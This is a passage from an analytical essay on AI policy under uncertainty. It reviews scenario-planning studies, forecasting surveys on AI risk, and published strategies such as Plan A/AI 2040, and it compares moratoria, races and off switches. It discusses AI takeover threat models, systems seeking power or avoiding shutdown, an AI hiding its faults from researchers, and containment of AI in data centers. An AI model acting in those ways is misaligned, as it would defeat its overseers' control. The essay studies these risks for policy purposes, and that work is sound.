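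In *Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, participants forecast demand for products and decided how much to make, and those who also received scenarios made worse production decisions. They seem to have discounted whichever scenario conflicted with the latest demand, which strengthened their tendency to see a trend in random movements. The scenarios also left their overconfidence unchanged. A reader given one fast and one slow AI scenario might likewise favor whichever fits the latest product release.

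*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on three one-day workshops at American transportation agencies, which were choosing investments in roads, railways and ports for the next thirty years. The participants included company owners, transportation executives and government planners. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, while giving every scenario a similar mix of organizations. Each group discussed its scenario and scored each investment by how useful it would be in that scenario. The groups then compared scores and identified robust investments, meaning those that were useful in all or most scenarios and wasteful in none.

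In two of the workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were, at three points: before reading any scenario, after working on one, and after seeing them all. They were asked to judge for the next thirty years as they would actually turn out, without assuming that any scenario was true. At a seaport, 288 of 404 judgments changed after the experts had worked on a single scenario. When the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgments became more favorable, and when it had found the investment wasteful, 69 percent became less favorable. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the assignment was no evidence about what would happen, yet it affected what the experts recommended for the real future.

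The experts may have had good reasons for changing their answers. An expert who imagines a boom in Pacific trade might notice a use for a rail line that would exist in other futures too. Phadnis and colleagues did not ask how likely the experts thought each scenario was, so we cannot tell whether the experts learned something about the investment or came to believe the scenario. The study also had no control group, and some answers would probably have changed if the experts had answered the same question twice without seeing a scenario. The researchers also relied on the votes of these same experts to classify investments as useful or wasteful.

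People who were most confident at the start were the least affected. At the port, experts changed 37 percent of the judgments they had called certain, compared with 71 percent of all judgments. Strategists who are already sure about AI may be equally hard to influence, although someone who is certain that an investment is right cannot become more favorable to it.

Average confidence at the port was almost unchanged, at 81 percent, after participants had seen all the scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments with students that had opposite results. After using scenarios, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins, while psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate.

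At the third workshop, 27 port experts chose between four ways of funding each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. After they had seen all the scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent, and the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 percent. This is modest evidence that people who consider several futures become more willing to keep their options open, as a contingent plan requires. It also suggests that planners should show people every scenario before asking what to do overall. Someone who spends months on one detailed AI scenario is in the same position as the experts before they had seen all the scenarios.

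In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that scenario exercises could inflate the probabilities experts assigned, so that their estimates for a complete set of alternatives added up to more than 100 percent. A detailed story makes an outcome easier to imagine, and people may not lower their estimates of the other outcomes to compensate.

Suppose an official puts the probability that alignment is hard at 30 percent. She then reads four detailed accounts of different ways it could be hard and gives each of them 15 percent, while leaving easy alignment at 70. Her estimates now total 130 percent. If she scales them back to 100, hard alignment comes to 46 percent. That is above the 43 percent at which the choice between proceeding and halting switched in the earlier example, so reading the accounts has reversed her choice without giving her any evidence.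 She can guard against this by writing down her probabilities before she reads the accounts, and by asking for equally detailed accounts of how alignment could be easy.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, tested whether people who disagree about AI could come to agree on probabilities by talking for long enough. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other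 members of the effective altruism community.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes. They concentrated on questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The medians were:

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
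| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

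The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to about 20, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. It is also not unusual for opponents to keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint studies with their critics. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent called the matter complicated.

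One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that when one of the top cruxes is resolved in 2030, it should close only about 5 percent of the gap between the median pair of opponents, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. The concerned group most wanted evidence about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics most wanted evidence about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though widely debated, were a weak crux for both groups.

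A skeptic with consistent probabilities cannot expect an ordinary event to raise her estimate of catastrophe to the other group's 20 percent. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the chance of some test result at 12 percent, seeing that result should raise her estimate to no more than 1 percent, even if she thinks catastrophe could happen only after it. To reach 20 percent, she would need to see something she had thought at most 0.6 percent likely.

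However, a skeptic can support a contingent plan without being converted. If the switching probability for some precaution is 1 percent, a result she thought 12 percent likely could be enough for her to support that precaution. The finding about METR is therefore encouraging, since both groups treated tests for dangerous abilities as relevant evidence. A test can be a workable trigger even if most of the disagreement remains.

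Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how difficult it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. A scenario can specify the first three, but specifying society's response would mean assuming some of the policies that people are trying to choose.

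The groups also reasoned differently. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and it gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This difference would remain even if the groups agreed on a scenario. For example, if both assumed that alignment was hard and takeoff fast, they would still need theoretical arguments to judge whether a treaty or a new safety technique would work, since nobody has seen those conditions. The project did not ask which policies they would choose.

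### How forecasts have moved since 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly survey of a larger panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If the panel did reach that agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

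Since the summer of 2025, both groups had also raised their average estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040. On a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months. But these figures do not show whether the two sides of 2023 have moved closer, because these experts were not chosen for being worried about AI and the question was about the size of the effect, not catastrophe.

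Forecasters can all move their estimates in the same direction and still disagree as much as before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and reports that everyone who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If a person who expected AGI in 2060 and a person who expected it in 2035 both move their estimates five years earlier, they are still 25 years apart. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

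### Disagreement within a scenario

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people agree once they accept a scenario. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey described three scenarios for AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take an expert five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and then forecast the American economy in each.

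The economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 percent. Their median forecast of annual growth over the five years to 2030 was 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. But they disagreed widely about growth in the rapid scenario, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

Karger and colleagues then divided the total variation in the growth forecasts by source. About 84 percent came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what growth would be within a scenario accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress for only 0.3 percent. By this measure, if the economists had agreed on the probabilities of the scenarios, the total variation would have been almost the same.

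One reason is that these economists did not expect growth to differ much between the scenarios. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability below about 7 percent, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Moving from the lower figure to the higher would raise expected growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The probability would matter much more to someone who expects growth of 30 percent a year in the rapid scenario, a rate some writers have suggested advanced AI could bring about. For that person, the same move would raise expected growth by nearly 4 points.

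Because the method combines the slow and moderate scenarios, it also counts disagreement over which of the two is more likely as disagreement about economics rather than AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different AI abilities within the same scenario, although the written explanations suggest that most understood the scenarios in similar ways. The sample is also small, as the researchers invited 4,866 experts and analyzed answers from 121. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people considering the same scenario will expect the same outcomes.

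Different expectations do not always lead to different policies, as the example of the two business partners showed. The survey's policy questions do not show whether respondents' expectations changed which policies they supported. Respondents estimated the effects of six policies both in the rapid scenario and in the future they expected, but they said only once, without assuming any scenario, whether they supported each policy. An economist who opposed a government job guarantee now but would want one if AI could do most work had no way to report that difference.

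The answers show that people with similar forecasts can want very different policies. Economists and the public gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities, 14 and 18 percent on average, and their median forecasts of growth were almost the same. Yet 57 percent of the public supported a job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of economists. The two groups may disagree about how well government programs work or what the government owes people without jobs, and better forecasts of AI progress would not settle either question.

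### Interviews, conditional forecasts and extra years

People who work on AI safety also disagree about more than probabilities. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organization FAR AI published in 2024, reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree that misaligned AI would take over, and two explicitly rejected this. Four thought a hard takeoff likely and one thought it unlikely. Some said the field had made a mistake by neglecting policy, and some said it had made one by campaigning for an unhelpful pause. These figures count views that came up in conversation. The interviewer could not get anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic, to take part.

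One of the interview questions came close to asking about policy within a scenario. It told people to imagine a world in which the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and asked what the community had done. But each person could imagine a different catastrophe. If one described a treaty and another a technical breakthrough, they might have disagreed about policy or been thinking of different worlds.

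Two interviewees wanted to focus on the scenario in which human-level AI resembles current language models, however likely that is, because researchers can study such models now but cannot study systems that nobody has invented. Someone who expects a different kind of AI could accept this argument if she thinks that work on future systems is nearly impossible today.

In a two-day workshop in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, examined how policy might affect which AI scenario occurs. About 20 forecasters and specialists considered four scenarios for 2030 that differed in takeoff speed and in how far companies and countries cooperated. They identified developments that would push the world toward each scenario, then forecast how policies would affect those developments. For example, they put the chance of more than ten organizations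 being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51 or 68 percent, depending on policy toward computer hardware.

Such forecasts help with the problem that actions can change the odds of each scenario, because they estimate how a policy would affect those odds. They do not show which policy is best once a scenario has occurred. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned against treating the figures as authoritative.

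Much of the argument over halting AI development depends on how much a delay would improve the chance of solving alignment. Suppose two researchers both put that chance at 50 percent today. If one thinks ten more years would raise it to 90 percent and the other thinks only to 55, the first should be willing to give up far more for a halt. A 2021 survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, drew answers from 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. It asked how much existential risk came from too little technical safety research, but not how each additional year would change the risk. Some advocates of a controlled takeoff have said online that they are trying to collect such estimates, but no published survey provides them.

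### The missing study

No published study has asked people on opposite sides of the AI dispute which policy they would prefer in each of several scenarios. The claim that they disagree about probabilities but would agree on what to do in each case is therefore untested.

A suitable study could recruit 50 people from each side. The margin of error for the share who favor a halt would then be at most about 14 percentage points either way, compared with as much as 30 for a group of 11, as in 2023. The researchers could build eight scenarios from three facts: whether takeoff lasts months or years, whether ordinary testing is enough to align AI, and whether the leaders of a rival state fear losing control of it. The descriptions should not mention whether inspections or treaties succeed, since that would settle the policy question in advance.

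Participants would score the same list of actions from 0 to 100 in every scenario, estimate each scenario's probability and choose one action to take today. Half would estimate the probabilities before reading the detailed descriptions and half afterward, which would show whether the descriptions inflate those estimates. To avoid the effect that Phadnis and colleagues observed, everyone would see all eight scenarios before making an overall choice.

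The researchers could then combine one person's probabilities with the other's scores to find out what the two sides disagree about. Consider two officials who accept most of the earlier table. Both think proceeding is worth 100 points if alignment is easy and 20 if it is hard, and that halting is worth 70 if it is easy. The optimist puts the probability of hard alignment at 10 percent and thinks a halt would be worth only 25 points in that case, because other countries would carry on. The pessimist puts the probability at 80 percent and thinks a halt would be worth 60.

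| Probability of hard alignment | Value of halting if alignment is hard | Expected value of proceeding | Expected value of halting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's, 10% | Optimist's, 25 | 92 | 65.5 | Proceed |
| Pessimist's, 80% | Optimist's, 25 | 36 | 34 | Proceed |
| Optimist's, 10% | Pessimist's, 60 | 92 | 69 | Proceed |
| Pessimist's, 80% | Pessimist's, 60 | 36 | 62 | Halt |

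If the pessimist persuaded the optimist to raise her probability of hard alignment from 10 to 80 percent, the optimist would still want to proceed, because she would switch only at about 86 percent. Convincing her only that a halt would work would not change her choice either. If most pairs were like this, it would be a waste of time to argue about probabilities alone or to agree to set them aside. If most pairs instead gave similar scores and differed only in their probabilities, the claim would have passed its first test.

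Agreement on paper might still not help people act, so the researchers could put participants into mixed pairs and give each pair real money to spend on AI policy or research, which the funder would keep if they could not agree. Half the pairs would first spend a day comparing their answers scenario by scenario, and the other half would spend it arguing about probabilities. The researchers would then count how many pairs in each half agreed on how to spend the money.

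## Published AI strategies that assign a policy to each scenario

Several writers have published what they would do in each AI scenario, but nobody has yet asked both sides of the AI dispute what they would do. Each published answer reflects the judgment of one person or team, so it can't show how many others would agree. Comparing the answers is still useful, because if two writers recommend different policies for the same scenario, they must disagree about something other than how likely it is.

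### Early attempts

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, classified scenarios by takeoff speed and by three levels of alignment difficulty. At the easy level, ordinary training produces systems with acceptable goals, and governance mainly has to get people and AI systems to follow agreed rules. At the middle level, researchers can develop alignment methods that work, but a careless company could skip them, so governance has to ensure that they are applied to every early advanced system. At the hard level, only a proof of safety would be enough, and nobody knows how to produce one, so governments would have to stop dangerous systems from being built, perhaps by limiting computing power.

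In a fast takeoff, governments would need nearly all of this in place beforehand. Manheim concluded that a fast takeoff and greater alignment difficulty both shift effort toward the years before advanced AI arrives. People who fear one and people who fear the other could therefore agree to start early, though they might not agree on what to build.

A reader objected that the two dimensions are not independent. Much pessimism about alignment rests on the expectation that AI abilities will jump suddenly and that safety methods that worked before will then fail. Manheim replied that speed and difficulty are still separate questions. If the reader is right, there is little reason to assign a policy to a box such as "fast takeoff, easy alignment", and deciding which boxes to ignore requires judging how likely they are.

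In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now. The people who already worry about it will therefore do most of the research, and they should try to solve the technical problem. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems will show many of the same faults before more powerful ones do, and companies will work on those faults for commercial reasons. The worried researchers should then predict what companies will neglect and work on that. He came to expect, for example, that companies would use AI systems to help check other AI systems without being urged to, because the idea is so obvious.

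Shlegeris adds that even after colleagues had mostly persuaded him to expect a slow takeoff, he sometimes misunderstood them because he was still picturing his work as if takeoff would be fast. People can change their minds about which scenario is likely and still follow the plan that suited the one they used to expect.

Corin Katzke made a more general case for planning by scenario in a 2024 post for Convergence Analysis. AI experts' survey answers change with the wording of the question, and Metaculus predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. Katzke therefore recommends testing strategies against several plausible futures, each defined by a few "strategic parameters" such as timelines or alignment difficulty.

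The number of scenarios grows quickly as parameters are added. Three timelines and three levels of difficulty make nine scenarios, which a person can work through one at a time. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law, examined five sets of possibilities separately because the sets combine into 486 scenarios. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios, and reduced these to four by asking experts which values were likely. Katzke points out that the four scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, and that relying on forecasts was the original problem. He also concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so strategists must still decide which scenarios are more likely.

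### A map of three strategies

The same group's strategy map, also from 2024, uses only two parameters. The first is the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, divided into under 5 years, 5 to 20 years, and over 20 years. The second is alignment difficulty on a ten-point scale. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as inspecting a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

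The map compares three strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers use AI to build defenses, for example against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, before dangerous AI spreads. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small group of allies takes control of its AI companies, or comes close to it, and races to build aligned AI first. Under a global moratorium, countries jointly stop AI from advancing past a certain level until they have the safeguards to go on. In outline, the recommendations are:

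| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions, or strategic advantage around levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative development |
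| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If alignment is nearly impossible, it does not matter who wins a race, because every competitor would build an AI that turns on its makers. The researchers call this a "suicide race", and it is their main reason for a moratorium in the bottom row. With more than 20 years to go, they prefer cooperation even in that row, because scientists might find a safer kind of AI in that time, and campaigners who demanded a moratorium now could use up their political support long before it was needed.

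When alignment is easy and time is short, the researchers worry more about misuse. Dangerous abilities would spread faster than society could adopt defenses, and a single accountable project could keep them from spreading. With decades left, starting a race for strategic advantage would only speed up AI and provoke rivals. Their reasoning is least settled for moderate alignment difficulty, which they say needs the most further work. They write in one passage that strategic advantage matters more as alignment gets easier, and in another that the case for it gets stronger as alignment gets harder.

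In drawing the map, the researchers assume that China might negotiate in good faith, that strong evidence of danger could lead countries to slow down together, and that companies might follow rules on safety testing. They also assume that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies, which they admit is unrealistic. Most importantly, they treat all three as possible. They think cooperation would be the easiest to enact, since it extends existing policy, and a moratorium the hardest, but they leave this ranking out of their recommendations.

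Because of that omission, two officials could agree that a moratorium is best if alignment is hard and the timeline is short, but still disagree about whether to attempt one. The first might think a treaty is achievable, while the second expects it to collapse within a year.

The researchers also compare how easily a government could change course. It could gradually tighten the rules of cooperative development until they amounted to a moratorium, but a race is hard to call off once rivals have joined it. Ending a moratorium might be dangerous if chips had kept improving, because AI could then advance very fast. The researchers suggest cooperation as the default when nobody knows which scenario is real, if circumstances allow it. Like any contingent plan, this works only if the government has time to switch, and with AI less than five years away it might not.

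### What uncertainty does to the map

A reader of the map disputed the top row, arguing that cooperation is the right choice only if alignment is extremely likely to be easy. The reader argued that a misaligned AI would do so much more harm than a moratorium that even a modest chance of hard alignment should favor a moratorium, unless the moratorium would probably prevent good AI forever.

One of the researchers answered that the recommendations state what is best for someone who is certain of the timeline and the difficulty of alignment. The researcher agreed that with full probability distributions, a moratorium would probably be the best option more often than the map suggests, especially for people who take short timelines or hard alignment seriously. But an attempt at a moratorium might fail. The most careful developers could lose their lead, and someone else could then build a misaligned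 system that nobody had prepared defenses against. The researcher considered a half-successful moratorium the worst outcome if alignment is feasible.

Both are right for some values of a number that the map leaves out, the chance that a moratorium holds. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation is worth 100 points if alignment is easy and 10 if it is hard. A moratorium that holds is worth 80 in either case. One that fails is worth 60 if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard. The attempt then becomes the better choice at these probabilities of hard alignment:

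| Chance that the moratorium holds | Attempt it if hard alignment is more likely than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 12.5% or less | Never |

The reader's "modest probability" is enough to justify the moratorium if it is sure to hold. If it has a one-in-four chance of holding, only a convinced pessimist should try it. As the reader argues, counting a catastrophe as a far greater loss would lower these thresholds, but it would not strengthen the case for a moratorium that was no better than cooperation at preventing a catastrophe.

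The same reader thought the map was too favorable to strategic advantage, arguing that a government should race only if it is confident that it would win and that the world would be better off if it did. The researcher preferred American control to Chinese control, but replied that the winner's identity matters less than whether a single project, under any government, is safer than letting the technology spread to people who would misuse it. A strategist can be certain about timelines and alignment difficulty and still not know whether a single project is safer.

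### Scenarios made of political choices

The other recent strategies distinguish scenarios by what governments and companies decide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four ways countries might respond to advanced AI.

In the first scenario, countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and eventually use it. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. The third, "light-touch", resembles the present, with private companies under limited regulation. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This requires security at AI companies to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what the companies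 are doing.

Barnett and Scher rate the four scenarios on four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad values locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The off switch dominates the other three, so a person who accepts the ratings can prefer it without deciding which danger matters most. The ratings for loss of control reflect the institute's view that alignment is very hard, but the off switch would still dominate if an optimist changed that whole column to "low".

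An optimist might still reject a halt for reasons outside the table. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and is not a complete strategy. The ratings apply to a halt that countries succeed in carrying out, so they don't measure the risk of trying and failing. The report proposes studying that risk. Most of the report is a catalog of about 400 research questions, many on how to build the switch, police a halt, or move to one from another scenario.

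The report cites the earlier map as one of the two most similar previous works. The map treats cooperation as the default, while Barnett and Scher call light-touch development extremely unsafe. Cooperation can include strict regulation, so it is not the same as light-touch development. But the institute also doubts cooperation's central plan, which is to build defenses before attackers get the same technology. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, easy alignment and a long timeline would not be enough to make cooperation safe.

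Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, has called their plan the broadest that anyone has published. He objects that most other plans fail if any one of several conditions is false. He counts eight such conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan, including that the company can align an early AI well enough to help with the next one. Even if each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43 percent.

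Dickens wants plans whose parts depend on different assumptions, so that if one assumption is false, the other parts can still work. If three independent measures each had a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 87.5 percent. Google's plan does some of this by both training a model to have good aims and restraining it in case the training fails. The argument depends on probabilities, and Dickens acknowledges that what matters is how likely the conditions are to all hold, with their number only a rough guide. It also assumes that the measures do not interfere with one another. According to the map researchers, a failed moratorium can damage both cooperation and strategic advantage by slowing the most careful developers, and a plan that pursued all three at once might be weaker than any one of them.

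Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, makes political will the only variable. The plans differ in how much time the most careful developers can spend on safety before somebody overtakes them:

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
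| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company has limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He recommends focusing on Plans C and D, which means getting safety-minded staff into AI companies and persuading the companies' leaders. Under Plan E, the main task is to create more political will.

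The staff of an AI company can usually tell whether a treaty exists or whether their managers will delay a product, so they can follow a plan contingent on this variable without waiting for a scientific discovery. Alignment difficulty, by contrast, may stay hidden until it is too late.

The drawback is that people can change the amount of political will, and so how likely each scenario is. By Greenblatt's figures, a campaign that raised the chance of Plan A by 1 percentage point at the expense of Plan E would cut the risk of takeover by about 0.7 points. If Plan D is 40 percent likely, technical work for that plan would have to cut the risk of takeover under it by 1.7 points to reduce the overall risk as much. A list of the best action under each plan would leave out this comparison, which requires a probability for each plan.

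### AI 2040: Plan A

Greenblatt is also a co-author of the most detailed strategy so far, *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on July 9. *AI 2040* tells a story that the group recommends rather than predicts, in which the world delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in every important ability, until 2040. The group expects superintelligence to arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

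Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains the central agreement in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous buildings and the rest can be traced through sales records. The countries then raise a shared limit on AI abilities. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts and have very large numbers of these AI systems work on alignment inside data centers the systems cannot leave. They allow more capable AI only once that work succeeds.

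According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan has four principles. Countries buy time, AI developers publish their research methods, many companies and countries get access to the technology, and the arrangement is reversible. Reversibility matters because data centers built during the slowdown would make a renewed race even faster, so the countries would destroy those data centers if the agreement collapsed.

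The story also describes what an American president might choose instead in 2029. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages its rivals to gain time. Under Plan C, the leading developer uses up its lead on safety, and under Plan D everyone races. Plan S shuts AI development down. Most of these plans are close to Greenblatt's earlier ones with the same letters, but here they are policies to choose from instead of scenarios. A treaty with China, for example, is a policy for a president but a scenario for a safety team inside a company, which can prepare for the treaty but not bring it about. Katzke had noted that one actor may be able to change what another has to take as given, so a list of scenarios is useful only to the people it was written for.

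The group puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo estimates about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it does. The group still recommends Plan A because it considers every alternative worse.

Many critics rejected the scenario itself. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their replies. The journalist Timothy Lee found the story so implausible that he didn't know where to begin. Ramez Naam thought Plan A's controls on computing were likely to lead to authoritarianism and were justified by an imaginary threat, but he said evidence of a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control would change his mind. Andy Masley said he had no idea whether the assumptions were true, but when he granted them, he found the conclusions surprisingly hard to fault. Mowshowitz says anyone who does not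 expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because its downsides would be very real if superintelligence is not near. These replies fit the idea that the dispute is mainly about probabilities, though they come from a few people who chose to comment.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that he could not tell which world he was living in. He suggested that skeptics and worried people agree now on a set of alarming events, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of these events happened within a certain time, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Skeptics would agree because they expect no such events, and worried people because they expect them.

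Buterin considers it a strength that each side would accept the agreement for a different reason. As with a carbon tax tied to temperature, the important question is whether skeptics would want a slowdown once the events had happened. Someone like Naam, who says evidence would change his mind, could sign in good faith. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, because companies and governments have already rushed ahead after several events that people once regarded as obvious warnings.

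### Disputes that remain inside a scenario

Other critics accept nearly all of Plan A's assumptions but recommend a different policy. They expect superintelligence soon, think alignment is hard and want governments to act. Much of their disagreement with the group is about whether a halt can be enforced.

Readers of the 2024 map had already argued about this. One thought a moratorium would mean policing every personal computer, since researchers barred from large training runs would look for ways to make small ones work. Another compared AI chips to pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that governments restrict because criminals make methamphetamine from it. The first reader replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets through, and that a single leak could be fatal if AI helped somebody make a biological weapon. The second expected that, after a multibillion-dollar project built the first superintelligence,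 many years would pass before a few home computers could produce one.

How long an agreement based on inspecting data centers can last depends on how fast chips and methods improve. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader put the usual improvement at 100 to 1,000 times per decade for hardware and the same for software. Even at the lower rate for both, a system that costs $10 billion to train today would cost $1 million in ten years, cheap enough that inspectors could not find every attempt. If controls limited each to a tenfold improvement, the system would still cost $100 million. So the agreement can last only if it also slows the research that makes data centers unnecessary.

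Plan A tries to remove the reward for secrecy by requiring companies to publish what they discover, which would give them less reason to race for discoveries. One critic argued instead that publication has driven the field forward and that governments should make it a crime to spread new methods. The group answered that such a ban would leave the public less able to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another participant pointed out that the critic's version would put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of any very efficient method and each could run it in secret.

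A stricter halt can make cheating more rewarding. One reader proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines that equip them. A member of the group thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which gains little while everyone else is advancing too, could slowly overtake the rest of the world if it had stopped. The group has tried to model such projects and does not think the answer is obvious.

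People who think a halt could be enforced may still disagree about how long it must last. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too short, because an AI that understood its situation could hide its faults, and researchers would have to stop and start again several times. He doubts that even ten years would be enough if only humans did the research, but finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. Barnett and Scher say a halt might have to last decades. A contributor to *AI 2040* from Lightcone, which helped produce it, also favored aiming for a halt of more than 25 years, or a version of Plan A that restricts the chip supply more heavily.

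Alexander argues against waiting longer mainly because agreements break down. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips are another reason. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need somewhat more than a decade to become decisive.

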